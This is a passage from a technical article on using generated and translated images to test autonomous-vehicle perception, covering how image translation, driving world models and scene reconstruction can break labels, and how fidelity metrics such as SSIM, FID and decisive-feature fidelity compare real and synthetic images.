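$$\frac{300 - 100}{300} = \frac{2}{3}$$

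of the images that had them. The labels still say "pedestrian" in all 300. If the translator adds no new pedestrians, a perfect detector finds the 100 who are left, and the test reports a recall of 33%.

Translating night into day creates the opposite error. Only 100 of 1,000 night images contain a pedestrian, but 300 of the translated images should, so the network has to add pedestrians to 200 empty scenes. A perfect detector finds all of them, but these 200 detections count as false positives because the labels from the night images don't include the added pedestrians.

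A real translator will not match the distribution exactly. CycleGAN's discriminators classify patches of 70 by 70 pixels and don't measure the number of pedestrians per image, and the cycle loss discourages deletion. Even so, the adversarial loss favours deleting pedestrians. If *G* keeps every pedestrian, pedestrians are three times as common in its output as in real night images, and $D_Y$ can use that difference to detect translations.

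Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that image translation can add tumours to brain scans or remove them. They trained 11 CycleGAN models to convert one type of MRI scan into another. For every model, half of the source scans showed a tumour, while the share of tumour scans in the target set ranged from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new scans and used a classifier to look for tumours, which it found more often as that share rose. When no target scans showed a tumour, the model removed tumours from sick patients' scans, and when every target scan showed one, it added tumours to healthy patients' scans. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain, but side-by-side images also show tumours appearing and growing as the share rises.

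A developer could select night images so that 30% of them contain pedestrians. That corrects the share of images with pedestrians, but the two sets may still differ in the pedestrians' posture, distance or clothing, or in something nobody has listed. Cohen and colleagues warn that translation can change unknown classes as well as known ones.

The cycle loss may not prevent the deletion of a pedestrian, because the translated image can carry hidden information that *F* uses to restore the pedestrian. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such hidden information in the output of a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The translated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared when the second generator turned the map back into a photograph. The first generator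 had hidden them in a faint, fine-grained pattern in the map. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the recovery almost as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

A low cycle loss therefore doesn't prove that a pedestrian is still visible in the night image. The hidden pattern could also affect a detector directly, since no camera produces it, though Chu and colleagues did not test this. Compressing the images would remove much of the pattern but would not restore a missing pedestrian.

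### Adding the geometry of the scene

Later methods give the generator more information about what it must preserve. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) translated frames from *Grand Theft Auto V* into the style of Cityscapes in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*. They traced many invented objects to differences in layout between the game and Cityscapes. The top of a frame usually shows sky in the game but often shows trees in Cityscapes, so a discriminator can recognise real photographs by the leaves there, and the generator learns to draw trees in the sky. Some earlier translators also added a star-shaped logo at the bottom of the frame, because the bonnet of the Cityscapes recording car has one.

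To address this, the team showed the discriminator only small patches, about 7% of an image instead of the usual 30–50%, and paired game patches with real patches of similar content. They also gave the generator the game engine's record of each pixel's distance, surface orientation, material and lighting, and added a loss that penalised large structural differences between the input and the output. In 50,000 side-by-side comparisons, crowd workers consistently judged the results more realistic than those of rival methods. One rival, CyCADA, still added star logos despite having a loss designed to preserve the class of every region.

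Richter and colleagues measured realism but did not measure how many labels remained correct. They found that their method changed close-up pedestrians less convincingly than roads, cars and vegetation, because such pedestrians are rare in the real images. The method also depends on data from a graphics engine, so it can make a rendered night scene more realistic but can't turn a real daytime recording into night. *REGEN* (2025), which builds on this line of work, still lists the mismatch between game images and real datasets as a difficulty.

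Diffusion models can use similar guidance without a graphics engine. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which freezes a large text-to-image model and trains a copy of its encoding layers on images paired with inputs such as depth or segmentation maps. The copy feeds its output into the frozen model through connections whose weights start at zero, which keeps it from degrading image quality early in training. A developer could estimate a depth map from a daytime recording, add the text "rainy night" and get a new image with roughly the same shapes.

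Zhang and colleagues tested how closely ControlNet's images followed segmentation maps from ADE20K, a general scene dataset, by running a segmentation network on the generated images. The network's output overlapped the original maps with an IoU of 0.35, compared with 0.58 for the real photographs. Part of the difference may arise because the network performs worse on unusual-looking images, rather than because content is misplaced. ControlNet scored best of the methods compared, but an average IoU of 0.35 does not ensure that a particular pedestrian in the map appears in the generated image.

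The generator also fills in whatever the map doesn't specify. A depth map shows an object's outline but not whether the object is a person or a statue. A segmentation map may mark a group of pedestrians as one region without recording how many people are in it, so the number of people in the new image can differ from the number of boxes in the label.

*Sim2Real Diffusion* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2025) translates in the opposite direction, converting a vehicle's real camera frames into the style of the simulator in which its driving model was trained. Samak and colleagues report that this narrows the perceptual gap by more than 40%. Their image measures compare whole pictures or captions, so losing one small pedestrian might barely change the scores. Because the translator is part of the vehicle's driving system, deleting a pedestrian would be a failure on the road, not just an error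 in a test.

### World models as sensor simulators

A driving world model generates video that responds to the car's steering and speed, so a developer can test how the car reacts as a scene unfolds. Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained its first one, GAIA-1, on about 4,700 hours of driving in the UK, according to The Engineer's *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving*. The successor, which Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *GAIA-2*, was trained on about 25 million two-second recordings from three countries and can generate up to five camera views at once.

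GAIA-2 works in three stages. An encoder compresses the video, the world model turns random noise into new compressed video, and a decoder converts that into images. During the second stage, the developer can specify the car's speed and steering, the weather, the time of day, the road layout and a 3D box for each road user. The encoder uses only 64 numbers to describe each block of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high can fit into one block, and the decoder has to redraw the person from numbers that also describe the background.

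The boxes that steer GAIA-2 are unreliable as labels for the videos it generates because of how the model was trained. Wayve obtained its training boxes from an object detector, so people the detector missed appeared in the videos without a box. The company also hid a random number of boxes during training so that the model could cope with incomplete instructions. The model therefore learned that a scene may contain road users without boxes, so a developer who specifies two pedestrians may get a third without a label.

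Russell and colleagues measured how well the videos followed the boxes by running a segmentation network on 1,024 generated samples and comparing its outlines with the projected boxes. Agreement improved during training, but a rising average doesn't show how many pedestrians are missing or extra. The score is also hard to interpret in absolute terms, because even a perfectly drawn person doesn't fill a rectangular box.

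GAIA-2 can also translate real recordings. It adds some noise to the compressed video, then removes the noise while following new instructions such as "night" or "snow". More noise allows a greater change in appearance but erases more of the original scene. Russell and colleagues present examples that preserve the scene's content and the car's motion.

GAIA-3, which followed in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much training data. Wayve presents it as a tool for validation as well as training. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the company found tests in GAIA-3 closely matched real driving results and that rejections of synthetic tests had fallen fivefold. Without the original rejection rate, it is unclear whether rejections fell from, say, 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Wayve is working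 with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate the use of such models in safety evaluation.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, which it adapted to produce camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene and, through text, the weather or time of day. The company's examples, including a flooded street and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, show the range of scenes, but its announcement gives no measurements of realism or agreement with labels.

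*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, generates driving clips to match synthetic labels. It reports that adding the clips to the training data improved object detection, including in rain, fog and darkness. This suggests that most labels were close enough to be useful for training, but it doesn't establish that they are accurate enough for a test, since a detector can learn from data with a few wrong labels.

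Evaluations of these models increasingly measure more than overall realism. *M4World* (2026), which presents another driving world model, acknowledges that the usual realism scores don't directly measure whether a video follows its instructions. Its evaluation also uses a vision-language model to answer questions such as whether the scene is sunny, and checks objects within and across camera views. The benchmark *WorldLens* (2025) measures, among other things, whether an object keeps its identity over time and whether overlapping camera views agree. A pedestrian who appears in only one of two views of the same spot would count against the model, even if each image looked real on its own.

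These tests still leave a gap for scenes that nobody has filmed, where developers most need an answer. *VehDyn* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for driving world models draw their evaluation data from real recordings or internet videos, so they offer little to compare such scenes with. It also describes a benchmark, What-If World, that changes one physical variable in the instructions and checks whether the video changes correctly. That is closer to what a safety test needs, though a correct change in the scene doesn't guarantee a correct image of it. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

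### Reconstructing a recorded scene

Reconstruction keeps much closer to what a camera recorded. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives a colour and a density for every point in space, depending on the direction of view. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of small, translucent, coloured blobs. In both cases, the software computes a pixel by following a line of sight from the camera and blending what it meets:

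$$C = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j<i}(1 - \alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the *i*-th point or blob, and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. The software adjusts colours, positions and opacities until the computed images match the recorded ones. It can then place a virtual camera somewhere else.

The match can be excellent along the recorded path and poor a few metres away. A car driving straight ahead sees the road from almost the same angle throughout, and many different 3D scenes would explain those images equally well. Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead but the reconstruction puts the person at 22 metres and makes them slightly larger to compensate. From the original position, the image is exactly right. If the virtual camera then moves 3 metres to the side, and its focal length is 1,000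 pixels, the pedestrian should shift by

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 3}{20} = 150 \text{ pixels}$$

but shifts by only 136. A person half a metre wide covers 25 pixels at this distance, so the drawn pedestrian is more than half a body width away from the correct position. If the label comes from an accurate lidar measurement, a detector that outlines the drawn pedestrian perfectly scores an IoU of about 0.3 and fails the test.

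Moving the camera also exposes surfaces that the recording never showed. Richter and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods of this kind need viewpoints fairly close to the recorded path to avoid visible errors, and that the captured scenes are hard to alter. Samak and colleagues warn that NeRFs and Gaussian splatting depend heavily on their data and may leave parts of a scene uncovered. Waymo reports that splatting breaks down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, and claims that its own world model stays realistic in such cases. Waymo has an interest in that comparison, but the weakness it describes follows from how reconstruction works. For a test in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, the simulation must render the unrecorded space behind the cars.

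A generative model can fill the holes, but the filled parts are generated data and carry the same risk of invented or missing content. They may look more convincing than a blurred hole, which would make them harder to spot.

Reconstruction can also remove sensor noise that matters at night. If the software fits one colour to a surface that appears in 25 frames, independent random noise shrinks by a factor of five. A pedestrian's coat on a dark road may then be easier to distinguish from the asphalt in the reconstruction than in any recorded frame, unless engineers add the noise back with a sensor model.

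A paired test can measure how reconstruction errors affect a detector. Engineers leave some recorded frames out of the reconstruction, render the same views from it, and run the detector on both the recorded and rendered frames. The difference can be large. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, detectors lost about half of their mean average precision (mAP), partly because of misplaced objects. A reconstruction fitted directly to the recorded pixels should misplace objects less in views along the original driving path.

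Good agreement on held-out frames from the same drive is weak evidence that images from a virtual camera in the next lane are accurate, because there is no real frame from that position to compare them with. A second car driving in that lane could record real frames for checking buildings and parked vehicles, and also moving pedestrians if both cars record at the same moment. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out more generally that real-world content doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests would give the same result.

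### Can a network show what its training images lack?

Critics argue that testing on generated images is circular. Developers want these images mainly for conditions they have seldom or never recorded, but a generative network learns what the world looks like from recordings, so it cannot be relied on to depict conditions that those recordings lack. If the same fleet data trained both the generator and the detector, the two may also share blind spots, in which case the test data would not be independent of the detector.

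Two of the translation experiments support the objection. Zhu and colleagues report that CycleGAN failed to turn a ridden horse into a zebra because its training images contained no riders. Cohen and colleagues trained a simpler translator on matched pairs of scans with only a pixel-by-pixel loss. It was the least biased of their three methods, but it could not translate tumours properly if its training scans contained none.

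Supporters reply that a network can combine elements learned from different images. Cohen and colleagues found evidence for this too. When every training scan contained a tumour, the same simple translator still handled healthy scans, probably because each training scan also included healthy tissue. Similarly, a network trained on images of wet roads by day and dry roads at night might produce a plausible image of a wet road at night.

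Waymo says that most simulation models in the industry are trained only on their developers' own road recordings, while Genie 3 was trained on a very large and diverse collection of videos. It can therefore depict things Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as tornadoes and elephants.

Both replies have merit, but they cover less than a safety test needs. Recombination works best when the parts don't affect each other. On a wet road at night, headlights and street lamps produce reflections that barely exist in daylight and may hide the pedestrian, so darkening a daytime image of a wet road isn't enough. Ordinary videos can teach a network the shape of an elephant, but not how a particular car's sensors would record one. This limit is clearest for lidar. Waymo uses additional training to transfer knowledge from video into lidar output. If its fleet has never scanned a tornado, the simulated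 reflections from flying debris are extrapolated, and there is nothing to check them against.

A developer can test recombination directly by withholding from training a combination of conditions that the fleet has recorded. For example, the network could train on wet roads by day and dry roads at night, but not on wet roads at night. Engineers would then compare its images of wet roads at night with the withheld real ones. In its published validation of GAIA-2, Wayve withheld certain geographical areas, which tests new streets but not necessarily new conditions. Success with one withheld combination would make the network's images of other combinations more credible, but wouldn't prove them accurate. The method also can't test a condition that nobody has recorded.

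Developers can steer GAIA-2 with a compact scene description produced by Wayve's own driving model, which makes it convenient to generate variants of a real situation. But tests generated this way may not be independent of the driving model. If the model has learned to ignore some detail, the description may omit it, and the tests would be least likely to vary the details the model ignores.

### Which checks find broken labels

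Developers have several ways to check whether an image still matches its label.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the image back and compare it with the original | Content that the translator has lost completely | Content hidden in a faint pattern |
| Compare outlines or depth before and after | Objects that have moved or changed shape | A person who has become a post with a similar outline |
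| Run a second perception model and compare its output with the label | Large objects that are missing or added | Small, dark or partly hidden people whom the second model can't find either |
| Have a vision-language model answer questions about the scene | The wrong weather or time of day | A box that is half a metre out of place |
| Have people inspect a sample | Obvious errors of any kind | Rare errors |

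Scores that compare whole sets of images cannot replace these checks. In the day-to-night example, a translator that deletes two-thirds of the pedestrians may match the real night images better than one that keeps them all.

Human inspection requires large samples. If people check 300 random images and find no broken labels, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are broken. To confirm that added, unlabelled pedestrians are rarer than SMIRK's limit of one false positive per thousand images, they would have to check about 3,000 images and find none.

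A second perception model can check every image, but discarding the images it rejects can make the test easier. Suppose a translator correctly draws 1,000 pedestrians at night, 100 of them very faint. The detector under test misses 40 of the faint ones and 10 of the others, a miss rate of 5%. The checking model can't find 80 of the faint pedestrians, including 35 that the detector misses, so the developer discards those images as mislabelled. The detector now misses 15 of the remaining 920, or 1.6%, although it hasn't improved. A person should therefore inspect the rejected images before the developer removes them. Richter and colleagues avoided a related problem during training by not optimising their images to suit a segmentation network, because doing so can produce images that are easy to segment but not necessarily realistic.

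Reviewing the detector's apparent errors catches some of the remaining label problems. If the network has removed a pedestrian from the image, the test records a miss, and an engineer who opens the image can see that nobody is there. If the network has added a pedestrian and the detector finds that person, the test records a false positive, which an engineer can correct in the same way. But if the detector overlooks the added pedestrian, its output matches the label, so the test counts a dangerous miss as a correct result, and a review limited to reported errors won't find it.

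## How fidelity is measured

An image can match its label and still differ from what the car's camera would have recorded. Engineers have many ways to measure that difference, and an image that does well on one measure can do badly on another. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, give several of them a common form. It starts from a description *s* of a scene, such as "a pedestrian crossing a wet road at night", and the set *R*(*s*) of all real images that would fit it. A synthetic image $x_s$ is faithful if at least one of those real images is close enough:

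$$\exists\, x_r \in R(s):\quad D\big(\phi(x_s), \phi(x_r)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *D* is a distance, ε is a tolerance, and φ is what the developer compares, which can be the pixels, the perception model's internal features or its output. A fourth option is to compare only the errors that could endanger someone.

This test becomes easier as the description gets vaguer, because more real images fit it. The definition also requires only that every synthetic image have a real counterpart, not that every real failure have a synthetic one, so a simulator that produces only easy scenes could pass on every image.

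### Pixels, image sets and style

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images of the same scene in small windows. For each window it uses the average brightness μ, the variance σ², and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which shows whether light and dark areas coincide:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

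The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

A score averaged over all the windows in an image can hide a missing pedestrian. Suppose a translator erases a distant person, 10 pixels wide and 25 high, from an image of 1,248 by 376 pixels and changes nothing else. With windows 11 pixels wide, only 700 of about 469,000 windows contain any part of the person. Even if all 700 scored zero, the image would score 0.9985.

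A synthetic image can closely match a real one at every pixel and still produce a different output, because networks are sensitive to tiny changes. Cheng and colleagues prove that the outputs will be close if the pixel difference stays within the range of changes that the network tolerates around a given image. They use this result to explain the industry saying that "photo-realistic is not real".

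When no matching real image exists, developers often compare whole sets of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained to classify everyday photographs turns each image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those features in the real set *r* and the synthetic set *g*:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

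A lower FID means the two sets of images are more similar. But FID does not measure whether each image matches its scene. If a developer shuffled 10,000 synthetic images so that each carried another scene's label, the FID would not change, but the test results would be worthless.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving*, tried to separate the style of a dataset from its content. Their method passes each image through the early layers of a network, which respond to simple patterns such as textures. This produces a stack of feature maps $F_i$. The method multiplies each pair of maps point by point and adds up the results:

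$$G_{ij} = \sum_{h,w} F_i(h,w)\,F_j(h,w)$$

Because the sum runs over the whole image, *G* records which patterns occur together but not where. A second network compresses *G* into 64 numbers. Training moves the network's outputs for all real photographs closer together and its outputs for each synthetic dataset away from them. The style score for a new dataset is the distance between its average output and the average output for the real images.

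On test images, KITTI scored 0.10, Virtual KITTI 2 scored 0.27 and the older Virtual KITTI scored 0.31. BRISQUE, an established quality score that needs no reference image, rated Virtual KITTI 2 above the real photographs. Yao and colleagues stress that their network had no information about which of the two synthetic versions was more realistic, but a random guess would also have put the two in the right order half the time.

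The score is less decisive for choosing a translation method. CARLA images translated into the style of Cityscapes came closer to the real data (0.135) than those translated into the style of KITTI (0.172), but the order reversed under a second version of the score, which compares full distributions rather than just their averages. Yao and colleagues removed night images from two of their datasets and named night scenes as a possible weakness. They also didn't check the score against a detector's results. Because *G* discards position, a pedestrian could move from the pavement into the road and barely change the score.

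### Image scores and the behaviour of driving models

In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested whether image scores predict how a model reacts. They translated simulated images into a realistic style with CycleGAN and with pix2pix, a method that learns from matched pairs, and saved each translator at three stages of training. They ran a vehicle detector on 1,064 matched images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, and a lane-keeping network on 197 matched images from a model car on an indoor track.

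The table shows how strongly some of the scores correlated with the models' errors, as a range across the six translators for each task.

| Score | Sign a useful score would have | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Negative | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| Average squared pixel difference | Positive | −0.35 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.45 |
| Difference in the outlines of vehicles or road | Positive | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

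Pixel scores were somewhat useful for lane keeping but misleading for vehicle detection. With pix2pix, images with higher SSIM similarity to the real photographs tended to produce larger detection errors. FID also did better for lane keeping (0.64) than for vehicle detection (0.24), though those figures compare averages for only a few translators.

For the last row, Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a segmentation network on the classes that matter for each task, then compared only the vehicles, or only the road, before and after translation. Only this score had the right sign throughout, but a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in error. The correlation was weakest, at 0.15, for the fully trained CycleGAN, which a developer would choose because it was the only translator that brought the vehicle detector's errors into line with those on real images.

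The study also recorded which parts of the image most influenced the vehicle detector and compared them with the vehicles' actual positions. In this comparison, the outline score had the wrong sign for all six translators. A score that tracks a model's errors may therefore not track the evidence the model uses.

### Internal features and outputs

A developer can also compare real and synthetic images using the perception model under test. Each layer of the model turns an image into a list of features, and Cheng and colleagues' latent-feature fidelity requires the real and synthetic images to have similar features in every layer the developer selects. FID also compares features, but it takes them from a general-purpose network, which may respond to different things than the model under test does.

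The average difference between the features of a real image and a synthetic one gives equal weight to every feature, including those that don't affect the detector's output. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and the detector uses only five of them to decide whether a pedestrian is present. If a synthetic image matches the other 995 exactly but gets those five wrong, the average difference is tiny, yet the detector misses the pedestrian.

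Output fidelity measures how closely a model's boxes, masks or steering angles on synthetic data match those on real data, which avoids that problem. Averages over a whole test set can still mislead. If a detector finds 50 of 100 real pedestrians and 50 of their 100 synthetic copies, recall is 50% in both cases, even if no pedestrian was detected in both versions.

Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, therefore compare each object with its own copy. For object *i*, they take the highest IoU between its true box and any predicted box, written here as $q_i$, and average the differences over all *N* objects:

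$$\mathrm{IPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{synthetic}}\right|$$

The test case was detecting rocks in images of artificial lunar terrain. A detector trained on real photographs gave a difference of 0.23 for renders that used a general-purpose model of surface reflection. The difference was 0.32 for renders that used the Hapke model, which planetary scientists developed for surfaces like the Moon's, so the more specialised model came out less realistic. Even a difference of 0.23 is large enough to turn a detection with an IoU of 0.7 into a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5.

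The result also depends on which detector is used. A detector trained on the Hapke renders responded almost identically to both kinds of render (0.03) but very differently to the photographs (0.46). Chen and Negrut accept a comparison only if it includes the kind of image the detector was trained on.

A pairwise measure, which compares single objects, can count the effect of a small camera shift as poor fidelity. When Elmquist and colleagues rendered the same scene twice in the same simulator, with random camera shifts of about a centimetre and a degree, the detector's scores for individual objects changed noticeably.

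Their alternative, contextualised performance, compares groups of similar objects and doesn't need matched images. It takes an object from the real set and a patch of image around it, then finds all patches in both sets whose labels have nearly the same layout. The detector's IoU values for the real and synthetic patches form two distributions. The method measures the gap between them with the Wasserstein distance, which for groups of equal size is the average difference after sorting both from lowest to highest. For example, suppose the real values are 0, 0.9 and 0.9 and the synthetic ones are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Both average 0.6, but the distance is

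$$\frac{|0-0.6| + |0.9-0.6| + |0.9-0.6|}{3} = 0.4,$$

which reflects the one object that the detector missed completely in the real images.

Elmquist and colleagues tried this with small traffic cones in a laboratory. A detector trained on real images performed almost equally well on real and simulated cones, but one trained on simulated images did not. The method also measures the share of real patches with any simulated counterpart. This was about half when the team split the laboratory images into smaller sets. In a second environment, the more complicated arrangements of cones tended to have no match, so a small distance can describe mainly the easy scenes.

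### Errors that matter for safety

Under Cheng and colleagues' safety-aware fidelity, the developer lists the things in the scene that the detector should perceive, marks those for which a mistake would be dangerous, and requires the real and synthetic results to agree on the marked ones. If the detector misses a nearby car in the real image, it should miss that car in the synthetic image too. A car on a slow street, however, can safely overlook a pedestrian 200 metres away. If a simulator draws that pedestrian badly and the detector's output changes as a result, the change is a fault under strict output fidelity but not under safety-aware fidelity.

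To test this, the team selected 90 KITTI images and made three synthetic versions of each: one using style transfer to imitate CARLA, one using ControlNet guided by edges, and one using ControlNet guided by depth. They treated every object above a certain size as relevant to safety and counted how often three detectors found such an object in only one of the two images, real or synthetic.

Next, they tried to tune the generators by adjusting the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the finished images at five levels each, for 125 settings in all. The best setting produced 3–19% fewer disagreements than the worst, depending on the generator and detector. The best setting for safety-relevant errors was often not the best for outputs in general. It also differed between detectors, so a generator tuned for one detector may need retuning when that detector is replaced.

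These gains are weak evidence that tuning works. Cheng and colleagues measured them against the worst setting rather than the untouched images, and chose and scored the settings on the same 90 scenes, so some of the improvement may be luck. They leave a test on separate scenes to later work. The choice of generator mattered far more than the settings. With one detector, the best result for the CARLA-style images was 215 disagreements, compared with 592 for the depth-guided ones.

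The team also used a text-to-image model, DALL-E 3, to recreate scenes from written descriptions. They couldn't control how many cars it drew or where, so they couldn't compare the scenes object by object and instead compared the rate of missed nearby objects.

A synthetic image can pass the safety-aware test and still be misleading if the developer marks the wrong objects as safety-relevant. Size is a poor measure of danger, because a size limit meant to exclude distant cars could also exclude a child at risk. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 metres tall and 60 metres ahead is only 20 pixels high, and a car travelling at 70 km/h would reach the child in about three seconds.

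### The evidence behind an output

The same dangerous error can also have different causes in real and synthetic images. A detector might miss a pedestrian in the real image because of headlight glare, and in the synthetic one because the renderer drew the pedestrian's coat without texture. The safety-relevant errors agree, but an engineer who studied the synthetic miss would fix the wrong problem.

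Researchers at the University of Warwick, with partners including Siemens, have written three papers on comparing the evidence behind an output. *Quantifying Fidelity* introduced the idea in December 2025 under the name decisive-feature fidelity. It relies on a decisive-feature map, which shows where a small change to the image would shift the model's output. In their paper of November 2026, Safaei and colleagues compute the map in five steps:

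1. Run the model on the image *x* and reduce its output to one number *s*, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel shows drivable road.
2. Set a target that differs from this number by 0.1.
3. Alter the pixels gradually, for 60 or 80 steps, so that the output moves towards the target while the image changes as little as possible.
4. Among the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, pick the one with the smallest average change.
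5. Record how much each pixel changed and average the results over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. This is the map *M*.

In step 3, the search tries to make the following quantity small for the altered image *x′*:

$$J(x') = \big(s(x') - s_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + w\cdot\mathrm{mean}|x'-x| + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The first term measures how far the output is from the target. The second penalises large changes, and the third, called total variation, penalises speckled ones. The search finds a small change, but not necessarily the smallest.

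The decisive-feature distance is the average squared difference between the maps for the real and the synthetic image:

$$\mathrm{DFF} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M_p(x_r) - M_p(x_s)\big)^2$$

If a steering model relied on lane boundaries in one image and on the sky in the other, its maps would highlight different cells, so the distance between them would be large even if the steering angles agreed.

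*Quantifying Fidelity* used a somewhat different search, which replaces as few pixels as possible with plausible content. In an example with one real and one synthetic image, tuning a generator so that a drivable-area model would produce the same output on both reduced the disagreement between outputs by 74% but raised the decisive-feature distance by 16%. Across the 425 pairs held back for testing, tuning on the new measure improved output agreement and reduced the distance for all three models, by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. For lane lines, tuning on outputs alone reduced the distance slightly more.

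An engineer can't tell what to repair from a map of grid cells alone, so *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, October 2026) groups the cells by type of object. A segmentation network labels each cell as road, sky, building and so on, and the method averages the map over all cells with the same label. Comparing these averages shows which objects gain or lose influence in the synthetic image. Across 2,126 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, the steering model relied more on terrain, walls and sky in the synthetic images and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings.

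The maps in the steering results may not show what would have changed the steering. In a check on 50 synthetic images, the search typically ended 0.40 away from its target, while the paper's tolerance was 0.08. Both papers also define the pass mark relative to a calibration set, as the distance that 90% or 95% of the set stays below, so most pairs in that set pass however poor the simulator is.

### Ten generators and three frozen models

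The group's most careful test is its November 2026 paper. Safaei and colleagues used 96 matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, in which the virtual camera follows the path of the real one. They trained ten ControlNet generators to produce synthetic versions of these scenes. One learned only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI image. The other nine also received feedback on output agreement, decisive-feature distance or the object-based version of that distance, with one generator for each combination of measure and perception model. The three perception models predicted steering, drivable area and lane lines, and the team kept their weights fixed.

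If higher output agreement meant closer agreement in evidence, decisive-feature distance would fall as output agreement rose, and their rank correlation would be close to −1. The table shows the correlations the team found. Its second row uses 60 pairs from two scenes that were not in the generators' training data.

| | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 main pairs, three scenes | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
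| 60 held-out pairs, two scenes | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

On the held-out scenes, output agreement gave almost no indication of whether the model used the same evidence. Distances between the models' internal features were little better, with correlations of at most 0.20 in either direction.

A measure that produced only noise would also give a correlation near zero, so Safaei and colleagues built a test case with a known answer. They added a small patch to the corner of each image, whose brightness encoded the steering angle. They trained one copy of the steering model to read the patch and another to ignore it and use the road, then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The patch-reading copy's map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original model's map as the road-reading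 copy's map was.

This shows that the method can detect when a model relies on the wrong reason even if its outputs don't reveal it, at least for steering. The same construction didn't work for the other two models. The construction also compares different models on the same image, whereas a simulator test compares one model on two images. When Safaei and colleagues instead planted misleading cues in the synthetic images, using a simplified version of the method, the distances didn't change significantly. They attribute this to the simplification, but the method still hasn't been shown to detect misleading cues in synthetic images, which is the case that matters most for simulators.

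The explanations are noisy. When the team computed the maps with a second standard technique, the two sets of distances correlated strongly for drivable area (0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). One generator produced visibly broken scenes, with an average SSIM of 0.25 compared with 0.59 for the baseline. It still had the best object-based score of all ten for lane lines, so a developer who ranked generators by that score would have picked it.

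Tuning on the new measure did not significantly improve on the baseline for any of the three models, contrary to the result in *Quantifying Fidelity*. With 96 pairs, the test could have missed a small benefit. Safaei and colleagues note that the earlier study adjusted a few generator settings, while this one retrained the whole network and used a different evaluation. The search behind the maps also changed between the two papers. Nobody has yet run the earlier tuning method under the later test conditions, so the positive result has not been replicated.

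Safaei and colleagues restrict their claims to single camera images from a handful of scenes and describe the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. A large distance is a reason to inspect a pair of images or to reject the simulation as evidence, but a small distance removes only one of several doubts about the simulation. The method is fast enough for this use, taking about one second per image and model.

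### Is agreement between outputs enough?

A sceptic could reply that a safety claim is about what the car does, and that a pedestrian is safe if the detector finds them, whichever pixels it relied on. A detector may also have several good ways to recognise a person, such as by the legs in one image and by the head and shoulders in another, in which case a difference between the maps would be harmless. On this view, a developer should compare outputs on as many matched scenes as possible and leave noisy explanations out of the safety case.

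That position is sound where the developer has plenty of matched recordings. But simulation is most useful where real recordings are scarce, and there the developer has to assume that the agreement found on matched scenes still holds. Suppose the renderer leaves a faint bright edge around every figure and the detector relies on it. By day, the detector can find real pedestrians by their legs, so its outputs on real and simulated scenes agree. On a wet road at night, real legs blend into the asphalt while simulated figures keep their bright edge, so the detector would pass the simulated test but miss real pedestrians.

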